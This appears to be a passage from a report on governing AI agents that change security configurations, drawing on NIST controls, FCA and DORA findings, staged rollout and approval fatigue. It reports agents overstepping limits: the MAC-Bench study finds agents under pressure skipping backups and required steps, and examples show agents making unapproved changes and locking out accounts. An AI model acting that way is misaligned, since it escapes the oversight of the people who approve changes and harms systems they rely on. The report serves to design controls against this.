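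A companion guide, *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), divides the process into nine steps. For a forwarding finding on a container host, they would go roughly like this:

1. The scan leads someone to request the change.
2. Someone records the request.
3. Staff check whether this kind of change is exempt or already approved.
4. A specialist analyses how it would affect security.
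5. Testers try it on a copy of the host and find that the web application becomes unreachable.
6. A board looks at the test results and decides.
7. If the board approves, authorised staff make the change and warn anyone it will affect.
8. Someone verifies that the change went in correctly and caused no problems.
9. Someone closes the request.

Here the process should stop at step 6 with a documented exception. Control CM-6 calls for the most restrictive settings "consistent with operational requirements" and for approval of any deviation, so an exception is an acceptable result. NIST warns in the guide that a secure configuration may close a port or stop a service that an application needs.

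NIST's change controls focus less on broken functions than on weakened security. CM-4 covers only security and privacy. An addition to CM-3 requires organisations to test changes before completing them, but CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a third-party copy of the control, lists this as standard only for systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact. NIST also wants security staff on the change control board, because changes can have "unintended side effects" on security. For a hardening change, the board also needs someone who knows what the application does.

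Some risky fixes may never reach the board. The guide gives creating, removing and updating accounts as examples of changes that organisations typically exempt. The exemption makes sense when an employee joins or leaves, but an agent could also use it to delete an "unauthorised" account that belongs to the program that collects invoices.

NIST revised the catalogue in August 2025 to make software updates more reliable, in response to an executive order (NIST, 2025). One new control requires organisations to find and address the cause when an update fails, and another covers designing systems to keep working under attack. Victoria Pillitteri, who led the project, said in NIST's announcement that the revision emphasises monitoring both the updated component and its relationship to the rest of the system. That would be good advice for hardening too, but NIST's list of the changes doesn't include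 CM-3 or CM-4.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three types of change. A standard change is low-risk and follows a documented procedure that the organisation has approved in advance. A normal change gets its own assessment and approval, with more scrutiny if the risk is greater. An emergency change can't wait for that, so it gets a shortened review, and staff complete the paperwork later. NIST's guide has close equivalents, such as "unscheduled" changes, which go to the board as soon as practical after staff have made them.

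A tested script fits the definition of a standard change because it runs the same commands the board approved. An agent that composes a new fix each time doesn't obviously qualify. The board could approve a goal, such as setting forwarding to zero, but it wouldn't know which commands the agent would use or what else they would affect. The owner of the rented server approved two fixes and got seven other changes. NIST's guide also requires staff to test and document pre-approved changes before implementing them, but staff can't test commands the agent hasn't written yet.

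An organisation can get around this by having the agent write each fix once. The agent works out the fix on a test machine, people review and test the commands, and the organisation then runs exactly those commands as a standard change. Suppose it has 100 rules to apply to 1,000 servers. Reviewing 100 finished scripts for an hour each takes 100 hours. If the agent instead writes a separate plan for every rule on every server, reviewing the 100,000 plans for two minutes each takes more than 3,300 hours.

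The approval also has to state which machines it covers. A forwarding script tested on ordinary web servers is a standard change only for those servers, and container hosts need a separate decision. An agent could be very useful without changing anything, by inspecting all 1,000 servers and listing the ones that don't match the test machine.

Restoring a drifted setting can be an easier case because the board has already approved the value, and NIST lists restoring approved settings among the responses to unauthorised changes. But when Docker keeps turning IP forwarding back on, the drift is a sign that the approved value was wrong for that host, and the board should review it.

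### People, scripts and agents

The three ways of making a change have different strengths:

| | Human team | Fixed script | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of local dependencies | Often good, but incomplete and lost when people leave | Only the conditions its author wrote in | Whatever it looks up, if it looks |
| Repeatability | Fair | Same commands on every machine | Commands can vary between runs |
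| Speed | Slowest | Fastest | In between |
| Volume | Limited by staff | Very large, with one fix to review | Very large, with possibly a different fix each time |
| Separation of duties | A colleague or board approves | Reviewers approve before release | Depends on the software around the agent |
| Records | Often incomplete | The script and its output | Potentially every command |
| Accountability | The people who made and approved the change | Its author, approver and operator | The people who authorised its use |

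The agent's disadvantage in local knowledge may shrink. People don't know their systems as well as the table might suggest. The tax agency's project leaders, for example, found 92 applications missing from their own list. An agent with access to login records and network traffic could have more information about a particular server than a new administrator does.

Repeatability is harder to replace because the rest of the process relies on it. A test on a copy, an approval, and a trial on the first few machines are useful only if the same thing happens in the rollout that follows.

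Agents could improve the records. A program can log every command an agent runs, whereas people forget to write things down, as happened with the 323 improperly documented exceptions at the Department of the Interior. But a log of commands doesn't record who decided the change was worth the risk, so the organisation still needs the change request.

### How well the old process works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, reviewed the changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. There were more than a million, or about 35,000 per firm, according to King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives these failure rates from the review:

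| Type of change | Share that caused an incident |
| --- | --- |
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

The firms recorded over 13,767 incidents, of which 14% affected customers. That total is less than 1.4% of a million, so the 1.6% figure may exclude some changes. Most changes therefore went well, but failures could be serious. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* quotes the regulator's finding that changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones.

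These rates can't be compared with the 56% from the Hack The Box matches, because the firms counted only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded.

Approval boards in the review approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had never rejected one. The review therefore doesn't show that boards kept the failure rate low. The regulator suggested that they may act more as "flight control", preventing conflicts between changes, than as a check on quality. A high approval rate could also mean that staff fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Either way, an organisation shouldn't assume that its existing board will catch many of an agent's bad plans. FCA's *Implementing technology change* also found that firms relied heavily on manual testing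 and review, which would struggle to keep up with the number of changes an agent proposes.

DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, has more direct evidence. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slows delivery, and that the researchers found no evidence linking it to fewer failed changes. The finding comes from the *2019 State of DevOps Report*, which is based on a survey of technology workers. Data from 2014 to 2017 gave a similar result, according to a passage from the book *Accelerate* quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Octopus Deploy sells release software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it didn't do the research.

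These are correlations, and they could hide a real benefit. Suppose most firms have no board and 10% of their changes fail. Another firm, where 20% fail, sets up a board and gets its rate down to 10%. A survey taken afterwards would find the same failure rate with and without a board, even though the board halved that firm's rate. This is plausible because DORA itself says that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals.

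Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. DORA likewise advises against treating all changes the same way. It recommends review by a colleague, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. None of this advice applies only to people, so an agent's fixes could go through the same checks.

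DORA's surveys of software teams also cover the effects of AI. The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure based on how often changes fail or need rework. One explanation it offered is that AI makes it easy to write more code, so teams release bigger changes. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. Most respondents were using AI to develop software, so the findings are only indirect evidence about agents that change security settings. However, the explanation about bigger changes could also apply to an agent that makes a hundred fixes in one night.

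### One bad file, sent to everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and they crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis that August.

Falcon looks for signs of attack using detection rules, which CrowdStrike updated often without changing the program. One type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the part of Falcon that supplied them gave only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never read it. Then an update included a rule that required a particular value for that piece. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing piece.

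A program called the Content Validator had checked the file before release and passed it. The validator also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once. The company withdrew the faulty rules file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. It later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

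### Staged release

Staged release means making a change on a few machines first and continuing only if they still work. Suppose a fix breaks 2% of an organisation's 5,000 machines. If the organisation first applies it to 50 machines chosen at random, the chance that all 50 keep working is about 0.98^50, or 36%, so the chance of at least one machine breaking is about 64%. To raise that chance to 95%, the first stage would need nearly 150 machines.

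If none of the first 50 machines breaks, the organisation might apply the fix to 500 more. All 100 vulnerable machines would still be among the remaining 4,950, so about ten of those 500 would break, and the chance that none would is negligible. On average, this plan breaks about five machines before somebody stops it (one from the first stage, plus a 36% chance of ten from the second). Releasing the fix everywhere at once would break all 100.

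This works only if people notice the breaks before the next stage begins. If they notice only half, the chance of a warning from the first 50 falls from 64% to about 40%. A fault that appears only when a disk fills up or a quarterly job runs will usually get through every stage.

Choosing the machines at random also matters. IT departments often start with their own computers for convenience. If all 100 vulnerable machines are container hosts and the first 50 machines changed are office laptops, the first stage can't reveal the problem. A random sample might still include only one container host, so it is better to include several machines of each important kind.

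The first stage of a staged rollout is less informative when an agent makes the changes, because the agent may write different commands for each machine. The 51st machine may fail for this reason even if the first 50 keep working. The first 50 results still give a rough estimate of how often the agent breaks things, but if none of them fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. Changing the model or its instructions would make that estimate out of date.

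Finding a fault also helps less, because correcting one improvised command doesn't prevent a different mistake on the next machine.

### The limits of human approval

Suppose a reviewer has to check 240 of an agent's plans in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes for each, and 2% of the plans would break something. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time and will seldom hear about the five or so bad plans that got through. After a few weeks of this, even a conscientious reviewer is likely to read less carefully. This problem, called approval fatigue, gets worse as the agent improves, because bad plans become rarer and harder to spot.

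Sending the reviewer fewer plans would help. If only 40 of the 240 affect logins, accounts or networking, the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each and let automated tests handle the others. The organisation then has to accept that some of the 200 plans nobody reads will be harmful.

Reviewers also need better evidence than the agent's own description of its plan. A plan to turn off forwarding looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know about the containers. In NIST's process, testing comes before approval, so the board would see that the web page failed on the copy. If an organisation asks people to approve an agent's commands before any test, they must decide without the most useful evidence.

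A weakness stays open while its fix is under review. NIST describes the same trade-off for patches: a quick release gives attackers less time but is more likely to disrupt operations, while thorough testing reduces the risk of disruption but gives attackers more time. If a board meets every two weeks, a finding that arrives on a random day waits a week on average. Most settings can wait that long, but if a database is open to the internet, it makes sense to block outside access at once and review the change afterwards. A failed scan on the day before an audit is urgent for the people being audited, but the deadline doesn't make the weakness more dangerous.

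Delay can also make the eventual change riskier. DORA found that heavy approval processes lead teams to release larger batches less often. If thirty fixes wait for the same meeting and go in on the same evening, it is harder to tell which one caused a problem than if they had gone in on separate days. Senator Warner made much the same complaint about the patches he blamed for the November 2026 outages.

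### Agents that skip the procedure

All this assumes the agent follows the process. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested whether agents follow required procedures when someone presses them to finish a job. Their benchmark, MAC-Bench, has 847 rules drawn from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards, including the CIS Benchmarks. Some rules cover DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, where agents may have to run tests in a set order or make a backup first.

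To build the test cases, one agent wrote requests that made the task conflict with the rules, for example by having a chief executive demand a result by a tight deadline. Another wrote a simulated workplace in Python, with mock databases, servers and files. The agent being tested did the task there, and an automated auditor reviewed everything it did. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules the agent followed, with serious rules counting more.

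Without pressure, six models had compliance rates of 94% to 99%. With pressure from both authority and urgency, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%. For DevOps rules, the researchers give results for five models under high pressure:

| Model | Compliance with DevOps rules |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 15% |
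| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% |

The agents often skipped backups and other required steps to get the task done. A compliance agent could face similar pressure if a manager tells it to clear every finding before the auditors arrive in the morning.

Compliance depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. GPT-4o's overall compliance rate was 38.5% when a coordinating agent handed out parts of the task to others, and 72.1% when a single agent explained its reasoning before each action. Zhao and colleagues think agents given a small part of the job lose track of the rules for the whole. That would be a concern for designs like SHIELDS, which divides the work among four agents, although the two set-ups differ in other ways too.

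The exact percentages deserve little weight. No real system was at risk, the requests were designed to provoke violations, and the auditor could be a language model. The DevOps figures are all multiples of five, and the researchers do not report the number of cases or a margin of error. The five models are also well behind those now in use. The researchers did not compare the models with people under the same pressure, who also skip steps. NIST's guide says it is "not uncommon" for staff to change configurations outside the official process.

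The sharp drop under pressure is still a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. NIST's guide makes the same point about people, noting that without access restrictions, nothing stops someone from bypassing the process. For high-impact systems, CM-3 requires software that blocks a change until the designated people have approved it. An organisation can do this for an agent by having a separate program hold the passwords for the live machine. That program makes the backup, runs the tests and checks for an approval before allowing the change. Even if a message from the chief executive persuaded the agent to skip the backup, the agent would be unable to do so.

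### Who answers for the change

Many organisations must ensure that nobody approves their own change. With an agent, it isn't always clear whose change it is. An administrator may ask a planning agent to fix some findings, the planner may hand each one to another agent, and the server's log may show only the last agent's user account.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary access controls handle this badly because they judge one request at a time and usually consider only the latest account in the delegation chain. They can therefore allow a series of permitted actions that nobody would have approved as a whole, such as the two fixes that together lock out `root` and `ops`. Tallam proposes checking the whole plan, recording the whole chain, and giving each agent less authority than whoever delegated the task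 to it.

An agent asked only to audit the rented server could then have read the SSH configuration but not edited it, so the lockout couldn't have happened. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, has built and tested the part of the system that makes decisions, which takes a few microseconds per decision. The system hasn't yet been tested with live agents, so nobody knows how often it would stop harmful plans or block good ones.

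NIST's controls assume that people make the changes. Under CM-5, only "qualified and authorized individuals" may start a change. A stricter option for especially sensitive systems requires two qualified people to approve and carry out the change, and both are accountable for it. A second agent may well catch the first one's mistakes, but it can't share that accountability. Naming an accountable person doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone who approves 240 plans a day has no real chance to understand the changes they are accountable for.

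In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on adapting its controls to AI systems, which proposed separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. An organisation that follows the current CM-5 needs a qualified person to be responsible for each change an agent makes, and that person needs enough time and information to refuse it.
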